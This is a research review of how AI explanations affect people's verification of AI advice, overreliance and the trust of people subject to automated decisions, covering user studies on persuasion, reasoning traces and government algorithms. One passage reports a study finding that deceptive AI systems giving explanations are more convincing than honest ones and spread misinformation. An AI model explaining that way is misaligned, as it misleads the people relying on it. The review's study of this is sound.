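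*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents repeatedly choose between solving a task themselves, accepting the AI's answer and checking it. They learn the truth about the AI only when they check, while accepting answers unchecked gives them a noisier and more optimistic impression. An agent that stops checking therefore loses the evidence that might have persuaded it to start again. This result follows from the simulation's assumptions, and confirming it would take a long study of real users.

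### Reasons that settle the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more broadly that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the certificate for a hard computing problem, which is the information that makes an answer easy to check. For example, a computer can take an enormous time to find a way to colour a network with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour, but anyone can quickly check a proposed colouring.

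Most explanations in this field don't let the reader check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI highlights the phrases that led it to classify a film review as positive. Those phrases may really be positive even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. But if the question is where Albert Einstein was born, the reader can check the answer against a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia.

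An explanation's faithfulness therefore matters less than one might expect for a single decision. If an AI guessed the exit from a maze and then drew a valid path to it, the path would misdescribe how the AI got the answer but would still prove the answer right. A complete list of a credit model's weights would be faithful but would not show whether a particular applicant will repay.

Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and asked whether people with AI advice and explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. They did in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people check the AI's advice. They did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made those judgments when they already knew the results,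 and one of the five successes is the maze experiment itself.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a measurement for language models. The score is the share of answers that a reader judges correctly after seeing the model's justification. Right and wrong answers are weighted equally, so accepting every answer gives a score of 0.5. Answers that are easy to judge without the justification also get the same total weight as those that are hard. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score worse, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Adding outside information, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem, helped, but rewriting the justifications in a different style did not.

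Most of the readers in that study were language models, which Zhu and colleagues compared with 19 students. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without justifications and 81% with them. They could already check most of the problems alone, so justifications could save them little effort, as in the easy mazes.

### Evidence within reach

An explanation can also replace the evidence that people would otherwise check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation but no article.

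| Help provided | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% | 65 points |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% | 65 points |
| Explanation only | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% | 39 points |

The last three columns are approximate because they are calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. The problem hardly showed in overall accuracy, which was 86%, 83% and 81%, with no statistically significant differences. The explanation took the least time to read, but it gave people a verdict to accept instead of the text they needed for checking. The selected paragraphs saved time and still gave people that text.

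Keeping the evidence one click away seems to prevent the damage. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on factual claims and chose to use each verdict or do more research. They used right verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, whether they got an ordinary explanation, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty or no explanation. Fewer people opened all the evidence when they had an explanation (55% and 57% in the two groups) than when they had none (83%). *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a similar shift in an eye-tracking study, where explanations drew relatively more attention to the AI's advice and less to the shift plan people were supposed to judge.

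### Do people read the explanation?

The cost-benefit account assumes that people at least look at an explanation before deciding whether to use it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that many barely look at it. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. In one task, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option inside the explanation. Of those who saw it, 87% did not follow it.

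This is less alarming than it sounds, because the hidden test came in the easiest task and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. Across all the tasks, people spent about half as long on the suggestion when it agreed with them as when it didn't. The cost-benefit account would predict this, and it is often sensible. But it means people are least likely to check when they and the system have made the same mistake.

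When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could distinguish right advice from wrong slightly. Text explanations led participants with no previous experience of AI to switch 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong, so this group barely distinguished between the two.

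It is less clear that the explanations caused the switching. The odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with text explanations as with none, but the uncertainty interval was 2 to almost 22. Spillner and colleagues also tested text and bar charts in a second round with a different AI model, while the group without explanations came from the first round. The change of model may therefore explain some of the difference. They call their analysis of 283 people exploratory.

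### Six ways to show a model's reasoning

If the effort of checking matters, the layout of an explanation should matter too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through class announcements and showed them reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. The problems involved arithmetic, logic, and factual questions that needed several pieces of information. The researchers planted a single mistake in some of the reasoning and asked participants to find the faulty step, if there was one. Reporting a mistake in correct reasoning counted as a false alarm.

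| Format | Found the planted mistake | False alarms | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60% | 13% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 96% | 8% | 22% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 73% | 13% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57% | 19% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 91% | 21% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52% | 17% | 14% |

Participants found only 57% of the mistakes planted in the most popular format, which put a plan before the solution. They found almost all of the mistakes in plain step-by-step reasoning, and raised the fewest false alarms with that format. When asked which format best supported critical evaluation, they most often chose the series of smaller problems, which had the highest false alarm rate. A company that picked its format by surveying users could easily pick one that makes checking harder.

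The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain. Each participant judged one problem in the error test, in all six formats, so a 13-point gap in false alarms reflects only a handful of answers. For the factual questions, the researchers could plant mistakes in only two of the formats, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. Finding a faulty step is also a different task from deciding whether to follow an answer.

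Plain step-by-step text is probably not the best format for explanations. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people identified the exact faulty step 85% of the time with an interactive graph, compared with 66% with ordinary step-by-step text. Structure seems to help when it directs people to the step they need to check, but to hinder them when it gives them more to read.

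### Two loan files

Suppose a loan officer expects one recommendation in five to be wrong, and would spend 40 minutes to avoid a wrong decision. By the formula above, a check that would catch any mistake is worth up to 8 minutes (0.2 × 40). Reassessing a whole application takes 30 minutes, so without an explanation the officer accepts the recommendation.

In the first file, the system recommends refusal because the applicant's payslip shows a monthly income of $2,900. The officer takes a minute to check the payslip, which is in the file, and sees that the figure is $7,900. The explanation makes checking quick enough to be worthwhile, and the officer catches a mistake that would otherwise have gone through.

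Even this check catches only misread payslips. If those account for a quarter of wrong recommendations, the check is worth 2 minutes instead of 8, which still justifies a one-minute look but misses the other three quarters. The refusal may also be wrong even if the payslip does show $2,900, or right even though the system misread the payslip. Nobody can fully verify a prediction about repayment on the day of the decision. As Fok and Weld point out, of two borrowers with identical applications, one may default and the other repay.

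In the second file, the system recommends refusal because the applicant's spending resembles that of past customers who defaulted. The reason may be true, and may even be the real basis of the score, but the officer can't see those customers' records to check it. The officer must still either spend 30 minutes on a full reassessment or accept the recommendation. On the cost-benefit account, the explanation should make no difference, and if the officer becomes more willing to accept, it is because the reason sounds convincing.

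Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people in a somewhat similar position. Their participants judged AI answers to exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of them, and half of the answers were wrong. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76%, while acceptance of wrong ones stayed at roughly 54%. Explanations written afterwards to defend the answer raised acceptance of right answers to 75% and of wrong ones to about 58%. (Explanations that argued both for and against the answer brought acceptance of wrong ones below 50%.)

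Palod and colleagues conclude that the traces and the one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures look a little better than that, since acceptance rose much more for right answers than for wrong ones, but with only 25 people per group it is hard to be sure. The participants may have been able to follow some of the steps even if they couldn't have produced them. They had the whole question and lacked only the skill to solve it, whereas the officer with the second file lacks data that no amount of skill could replace.

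### What a refused applicant can check

All of these experiments tested people who received advice from a system, and none varied the system's power over them. Extending the account to people subject to a system's decisions therefore relies on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

A refused applicant usually lacks the same data as the officer with the second file, and more. She can't see other customers' records, the model or the bank's cut-off score. But she knows her own circumstances better than anyone at the bank. If the explanation lists her income as $2,900 a month or includes a missed payment in March, she can check it in seconds. On this account, she should be good at noticing errors in the facts about her but bad at noticing errors in what the bank infers from them. She can check much more if the bank gives the actual income figure than if it gives only a reason such as "insufficient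 income".

The benefit of checking is different too. The loan matters more to the applicant than 50 cents mattered to someone solving a maze, which should make her more willing to check. However, the maze solver could choose another exit, while the applicant has to appeal, and the appeal may fail. Suppose the loan is worth $2,000 to her, one refusal in five is wrong, and an appeal against a wrong refusal takes $400 worth of her time and succeeds half the time. Even a perfect check is then worth only $120 to her (0.2 × (0.5 × $2,000 − $400)). If the appeal took $1,200 worth of her time, checking whether the bank was wrong would gain her nothing, however clear the explanation was, though she might still read it to find out how to qualify next year.

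## When explanations raise agreement with right and wrong advice alike

The system gave the officer with the second loan file a reason she couldn't check. If she finds such reasons convincing on every file, she will follow more of the system's advice, both right and wrong.

For these experiments, it is most useful to call an explanation persuasive if it makes people agree with the system more often without increasing their sensitivity, which is the gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Such an explanation may be true, and no one has to intend it to mislead. It can even improve decisions if the system is right more often than not, as explanation A did in the earlier invented example.

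A study needs many wrong recommendations to measure persuasion well. The systems in these experiments are often right about three times in four, so someone who sees 16 recommendations may see only four wrong ones. A study can therefore show fairly precisely that an explanation made people follow more right advice, but leave its effect on wrong advice unclear. As in the maze experiments, researchers have mostly tested people who receive advice, and have varied the explanation rather than the system's power.

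### Reasons that carry no information

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested whether a reason with no content could persuade people. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier in New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard either an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one (the experimenter was in a rush). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

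| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and her colleagues explained this with a script, a habit people follow without much thought. In this script, people agree to a favour when they are given a reason, whatever the reason is. When the favour is bigger, they start considering the reason itself.

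The evidence is thin for such a famous experiment. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) found more than 1,500 citations, some in recent journal articles that mention the result without scepticism. But the effect of the empty reason was that 14 people agreed instead of 9. With the large favour, the advantage of the real reason was not statistically significant, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication by Valerie Folkes, compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave, which is hard to explain if people ignore the content of reasons.

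The result is also hard to apply to AI advice. Saying yes at the photocopier inconvenienced people, so a bigger favour gave them a reason to pay attention. But a loan officer finds it easier to agree with the system, however large the loan.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group got no explanations. A second got empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. A third read how the app used those details to calculate calories and nutrients, and how certain the recommendation was.

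On nearly every question about trust, the typical rating was higher with either kind of explanation than with none, and about as high with empty explanations as with real ones. Four of the ten people in each group given explanations chose the salad, while nobody without an explanation did.

With two groups this small, chance alone would put all four people who chose the salad in the same group about 9% of the time. The supposedly empty explanation also told people that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the mere presence of a "because".

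Still, Eiband and colleagues sensibly conclude that experiments should compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Otherwise a researcher can't tell whether an effect came from the explanation's content or merely from its presence.

Bad explanations can also make people trust or follow an AI less. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*My, my, how can I resist you?*) asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when it came with bogus explanations than when it came with none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Even accurate explanations can lower trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people trusted a software agent less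 when they were given full explanations of its behaviour than when they were given none, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complex.

So not every explanation raises agreement. People may accept an empty sentence because it sounds like a reason, but a visibly odd explanation gives them grounds to doubt the system.

### Early experiments with AI

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) compared faithful explanations with random ones. Participants judged whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's labels. Some saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced the classifier, some saw highlights on four random words, and some saw no highlights. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and the analysis covered 286 people.

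With the most accurate classifier, both faithful and random highlights lowered people's average trust rating from 3.0 to 2.7. But when this classifier was wrong, people who saw faithful highlights switched from the correct answer to its answer 36% of the time, compared with 17% for random highlights and 6% for none. Faithful highlights therefore misled people the most, despite lowering their trust ratings. These percentages are uncertain because such an accurate classifier makes at most about one mistake in 15 tweets. Papenmeier and colleagues themselves call the results on behaviour ambiguous.

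With the classifier that was 76% accurate, random highlights lowered trust from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful highlights did not change it. People may be more alert to nonsense from a system they have already seen make several mistakes.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Bar charts showing how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction did not affect how often people switched to its answer, or how accurate they were. Only nine people saw the charts, so this is weak evidence about explanations. People who saw a confidence score instead switched more often when the AI was very confident, but their decisions were no more accurate, partly because the cases that were hard for the AI were hard for them too.

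Lai and Tan reported that explanations improved people's decisions in a deception-detection task, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Zhang and colleagues reexamined the data and noticed that, with explanations, people had accepted more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was so much more accurate than people alone, almost anything that got them to follow it more often would improve their scores. According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiment in 2021.

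A meta-analysis cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that AI assistance improved people's performance on average, but adding explanations didn't improve it further than the AI's prediction alone. This is evidence against the idea that explanations generally help people catch mistakes. Explanations could still make people follow the AI more often, because following it more barely changes accuracy when the AI is only moderately reliable. If a system is right 60% of the time and an explanation makes people follow it 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by only 2 points, which a typical experiment would miss.

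### Two verdicts on a used car

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Nidhi Mishra and colleagues measured agreement with right and wrong advice separately. They recruited 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars, but not professionally, and showed each of them 16 used-car listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price. Participants decided whether each price was reasonable or too high, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that was right for three cars in four. Three automotive experts had supplied the correct answers.

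Half the participants saw a written explanation with the advice. Half of those who saw an explanation, and half of those who did not, also saw two more verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone. This made four groups of 60.

| Shown with the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
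| Nothing | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 points | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 points | 63.9% |
| Both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues call the last column appropriate reliance. It rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, mostly because people agreed with the AI more often. Following more of the right advice added 7.2 points to their score, and following more of the wrong advice subtracted 2.1, while their sensitivity hardly changed. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, higher than any of the groups. Across the experiment, when people overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

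Explanations alone don't account for the rise to 66.9%, since that group also saw the separate verdicts. Averaged over people with and without those verdicts, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, and the share of wrong advice from 60.0% to 62.3%. The increase for wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance, and so was the difference between the two increases. A modest benefit is still possible, since a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent puts the gain in sensitivity at 2.4 points, give or take 7.

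The separate verdicts are a clearer example of persuasion. When the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing both raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice they followed from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

People seem to have taken agreement between the verdicts as confirmation of the advice. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right in this experiment, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right three times in four whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so its mistakes could affect both. A loan officer could make the same error if she saw on a screen that an applicant's income and spending both pointed to refusal, when one model had assessed both.

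Participants received £2.50 however well they did, and nobody told them which of their decisions were right. They had little reason to check the advice carefully and no chance to learn from mistakes. People with money at stake and regular feedback might respond differently.

### Do reasoning traces only persuade?

In an experiment with hard exam questions, Palod and colleagues paid people 25 cents for each correct judgement. They call reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". In their view, only explanations that argued both for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

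| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 54% | 7 points |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 51% | 14 points |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

These figures are approximate because the paper's tables differ by about a percentage point. The figures for the traces, at least, don't fit the phrase well. If the traces had only persuaded people, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen along with acceptance of right ones, but it did not. People shown traces judged correctly 60.4% of the time, the same rate as people shown arguments on both sides.

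The phrase fits the one-sided arguments somewhat better, since they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though much less for the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues' own measure, false trust, supports the same conclusion. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer, 43.9% with a one-sided argument, 41.9% with a trace and 40.9% with arguments on both sides, so every kind of explanation did better than none. The researchers suggest that people who saw only the answer did worst because they knew too little to judge it unaided. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave useful information.

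There is still a good case for giving both sides, because people accepted wrong answers least often with that format. This matters most where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. A hospital might reasonably prefer that format to a trace even if both led to the same number of correct judgements.

The experiment is too small for the table to show whether traces inform people, persuade them or do both. Each group judged only 100 wrong answers in total. Assuming the judgements are independent, the traces' 15-point gain in sensitivity has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

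Other results in the paper support the researchers' worry better. After each question, the researchers asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, the highest share of any format, even though a different model had written those arguments after the answers were produced. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces, which the answering model had generated while working out its answer.

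When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly. Finding a trace helpful was therefore a poor sign that someone had judged well. It may not have caused people to accept the answer, however, since they rated the trace after judging the answer and may have found it more helpful because they had just decided its conclusion was right.

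### Which explanations persuade

In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested language-model explanations on general-knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, but people relied less on wrong answers when sources were given or the explanation was inconsistent. People can check a source, and they can spot a flaw in an explanation that contradicts itself, as they could when the highlighted path ran through a wall of the maze.

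People can also use explanations to win agreement with wrong answers on purpose. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports this result in its title, and adds that such systems can amplify belief in misinformation. One possible reason is that someone explaining a false claim can say whatever sounds best, unlike someone explaining a true one, who has to work with facts that may be dull or complicated. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people rated answers with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones when they did not see the two side by side.

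The form of an honest explanation also matters. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether tutors' messages to students counted as effective praise. Effective praise is specific and credits effort, so "good job" doesn't count. The AI's verdict was right for 16 of every 20 messages. Participants judged some messages without AI, some with only the verdict, and some with the verdict plus written reasons, highlighted words in the message, or both.

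| Help provided | Agreed with right verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (verdict hidden) | 76% | 53% |
| Verdict only | 83% | 71% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 85% | 72% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 86% | 77% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasons | 88% | 78% |

These figures combine the averages that Chen and colleagues give for tutors and for other participants. Written reasons made people agree more with both right and wrong verdicts, and both effects were statistically significant. Accuracy did not measurably improve. This pattern closely fits the definition of persuasion. People also took longer with written reasons, about 11 seconds per message compared with about 6 when they saw only the verdict.

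Highlighting had no significant effect on agreement with either right or wrong verdicts. This may be because someone who sees the words "you kept trying" in colour still has to decide whether they make the message good praise, whereas a written reason already includes that judgment. But highlighting slowed people down about as much as the written reasons did, and didn't make them more accurate either.

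The trained tutors rejected more of the wrong verdicts than the other participants did, but they also rejected more of the right ones and were slightly less accurate overall. With written reasons alone, the two groups no longer differed significantly in how often they accepted wrong verdicts. The reasons may have reduced the tutors' resistance, though the lack of a significant difference in a sample of this size is weak evidence.

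On the messages that the AI got wrong, participants gave the wrong answer 53% of the time without AI, 71% when they saw its verdict, and 77% when they also saw its written reasons. The verdict alone therefore added nearly three times as many errors as the reasons did. Much of the agreement with wrong verdicts was not deference, because these messages were hard to judge even without AI.

### The pull of a bare answer

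In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied the effect of an AI's answer by itself, without varying the explanation. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked each participant six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that were unlikely to appear in text online, so the language model they used was nearly always wrong.

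In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. Across the experiments, among people with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. So besides replacing "I don't know" with a guess, the AI must have led some people to give a wrong answer when they would have answered correctly alone. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

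Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. When people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked less often, for example on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3. They also got more answers right, but never as many as people without AI. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people with no money at stake declined to answer 1% of questions, compared with 35% for people without AI.

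Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't have been sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. Newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so someone used to such models might reasonably have expected good advice. Guo and colleagues' objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance applies here too.

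The experiments also can't measure sensitivity, because almost none of the AI's advice was right. It remains untested whether people would be as unwilling to say "I don't know" with an AI that is usually right. The experiments do show that people can defer heavily to an AI's answer without any added explanation, even when they are free to ignore it and lose money by following it.

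## How explaining a decision affects the trust of the person it concerns

A loan applicant can't ignore a bank's refusal the way people could ignore the AI's answers about films. An explanation may still change what she thinks of the bank and its system. Long before banks used AI, psychologists had a theory about why it might.

### Treatment as well as outcomes

According to procedural justice theory, people judge an authority by how it treats them as well as by what it gives them. Someone can lose a court case and still think the court was fair. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker set out an early version of the theory in 1975, and Allan Lind and Tom Tyler developed it in the 1980s. Authorities benefit when people see their procedures as fair, because those people are more willing to obey the law and cooperate, as Henning and Langenbach (2024) note in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness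 Gap*.

Later psychologists distinguished four kinds of justice, which Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) describe in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. Distributive justice concerns whether people get the outcomes they deserve, and procedural justice concerns whether the process behind a decision is sound. Interactional justice concerns whether the authority treats people with respect, and informational justice concerns whether its explanations are candid, thorough and suited to the person. A person refused a loan could complain that she deserved it, that the bank considered the wrong things, that its letter was rude, or that the letter didn't explain the refusal.

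Explaining a decision is mainly a matter of informational justice, but the theory predicts that it will affect other judgements too. A thorough explanation helps people judge the process, and people who think the process was fair are more likely to think the outcome was deserved. But an explanation may also show an applicant that the process is bad, so the theory doesn't predict that explaining a decision always raises trust.

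Binns and colleagues showed 325 people fictional cases in which a computer made a decision, such as refusing a loan or freezing a bank account, and asked them to rate each decision. People who thought the process was fair usually also thought the person deserved the outcome (a correlation of 0.69). Understanding the process was less closely connected with thinking it fair (0.40) or thinking the outcome deserved (0.36), and accounted for only about 16% and 13% of the variation in those judgements. These figures may overstate how much understanding matters, since people may say they understand a decision because they already agree with it.

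### A refused visa and a suspicion of fraud

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) applied the theory to government algorithms and distinguished two aspects of transparency that people often treat as one. Accessibility is whether outsiders can examine the algorithm. Explainability is whether people can learn, in terms they understand, why it produced a result. A government could publish its code without telling a visa applicant why it refused her, or tell her why and keep the code secret.

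The experiment varied accessibility and explainability separately in two scenarios. In one, the government refused a visa application, a decision in which officials have little discretion. In the other, it suspected someone of welfare fraud, where officials have much more. Explainability had a larger effect than accessibility on how trustworthy people thought the decision-making was. Part of the effect carried over to the human official, so a refused applicant may think better of the official because the software's decision came with reasons, even if the official did nothing differently.

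The effects weren't consistent across the two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of fraud. One possible explanation is that reasons matter more where officials have more discretion, because people have more cause to worry about arbitrary treatment. Another is that a suspicion of fraud is an accusation, and people may want different things from an explanation when they are accused.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in China, in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*. Explainability again raised trust, and transparency had larger effects in the high-discretion case, which fits the guess about arbitrary treatment. Accessibility also mattered, unlike in the original. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the result as mixed (*Explaining Why the Computer Says No*). That is fair for the study as a whole but slightly understates its main finding, since the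 effect of explanations held up in a very different political system. A government that publishes its code but explains nothing might therefore gain some trust in China and very little in the Netherlands, where Grimmelikhuijsen works.

Both studies measured opinion and varied what people knew about the algorithm, but not how much power it had. We also cannot tell from them whether people distinguished a justified suspicion of fraud from a mistaken one. To find out, researchers would have had to make some of the decisions wrong and give people some chance of noticing.

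### The Dutch police's fraud-reporting tool

The Dutch police have an online tool that assesses reports of trade fraud, such as fake web shops, and advises some people not to file a report. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen et al., 2025) describes two experiments with representative samples that used a mock version of this tool. Participants used it to report an online fraud, saw a recommendation and then decided whether to file. They were users receiving advice, but the police also had considerable power over what happened next.

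The first experiment, with 717 participants, tested two kinds of explanation, separately and together. A procedural explanation described how the algorithm had reached its recommendation, and a rationale explained why it gave that recommendation in this case. Compared with no explanation, either kind alone or both together raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 participants, tested a directive explanation, which tells people what to do to get the result they want. Its effect on trust was "limited but real", according to an earlier abstract of the work, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*.

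Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues conclude that explanations "in any form" strengthen people's beliefs about the system, their intentions and their actual behavior. They suggest that citizens may take a government's effort to explain itself as a sign of respect, whatever the explanation contains.

The experiments don't establish this reading of the theory, though it is sensible. All the explanations had some content, so people might have responded to that. In Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, an early account of the first experiment, Nieuwenhuizen says that a reason for the specific decision had a substantial effect on trust, while information about how the algorithm worked had only a small one. The later abstract reports limited variation between the types of explanation. If the early account is closer to the truth, effort can't fully account for the effect on trust, because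 describing how an algorithm works takes at least as much effort as saying why it rejected one report.

The police liked the early result and asked Nieuwenhuizen to rewrite the tool's messages. The new messages gave specific reasons, such as that the police system listed the web shop as trustworthy or that the person had not yet waited long enough to file. With the old messages, 72% of people the tool advised against filing had filed anyway. In the experiment, 9.4% of those given specific reasons did. The 72% figure seems to come from people using the real tool after losing real money, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. At the time, Nieuwenhuizen was still waiting to see whether the new messages would work as well in practice.

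Even a much smaller drop would matter, and whether it was good would depend on how often the tool was wrong. Suppose the tool advises 1,000 people not to file a report, and 50 of them have suffered a fraud that the police should hear about. If giving specific reasons cut filing from 72% to 9.4% in both groups, needless reports would fall from 684 to about 89, but justified reports would also fall, from 36 to about 5.

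The reduction in filing needn't be equal for the 50 victims and the other 950. Someone who reads that she has to wait another week can check the date of her order. If she reads instead that the police list the shop as trustworthy, she can't check the list, but she may know that the shop took her money and sent nothing. If the reasons informed people, the victims should have kept filing more often than the others. The experiments can't show whether this would happen, because every participant got the same recommendation.

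The result may also hold only for members of the public. *Just Like I Thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, reports an experiment in which explanations had no effect on Dutch police officers' trust in AI recommendations.

Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis describes another way explanations could justifiably raise trust. According to Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, public organisations that have to account for their algorithms often improve them. A survey experiment can't detect this effect because the system being explained stays the same for all participants.

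### Empty, general and specific reasons

Henning and Langenbach included an empty explanation in their experiment, which helps to show whether the effort of explaining is enough on its own. They recruited 4,250 people in Germany, representative by age, gender and education. Each participant read about three requests that public authorities refused. An asylum seeker asked to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother applied for a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and a graduate applied for a master's programme in psychology.

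Participants saw the decision with one of five levels of explanation. In the daycare case, some read only that the authority could not offer the mother a place. Others also read that it had followed the "applicable regulations", which is true of any lawful decision and so gives her no information. A third group read the general rule, that places depend on the capacity of the centres she had chosen. The last two groups read the rule and a reason specific to her case, either causal (those centres had no free places) or counterfactual (she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away).

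Half the participants in each group learned that a human had made the decision, and the other half learned that it was fully automated. They rated the decision's fairness on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average rise in that rating compared with no explanation, across all three cases.

| Explanation | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
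| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule and counterfactual reason | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule and causal reason | +0.82 | +1.22 |

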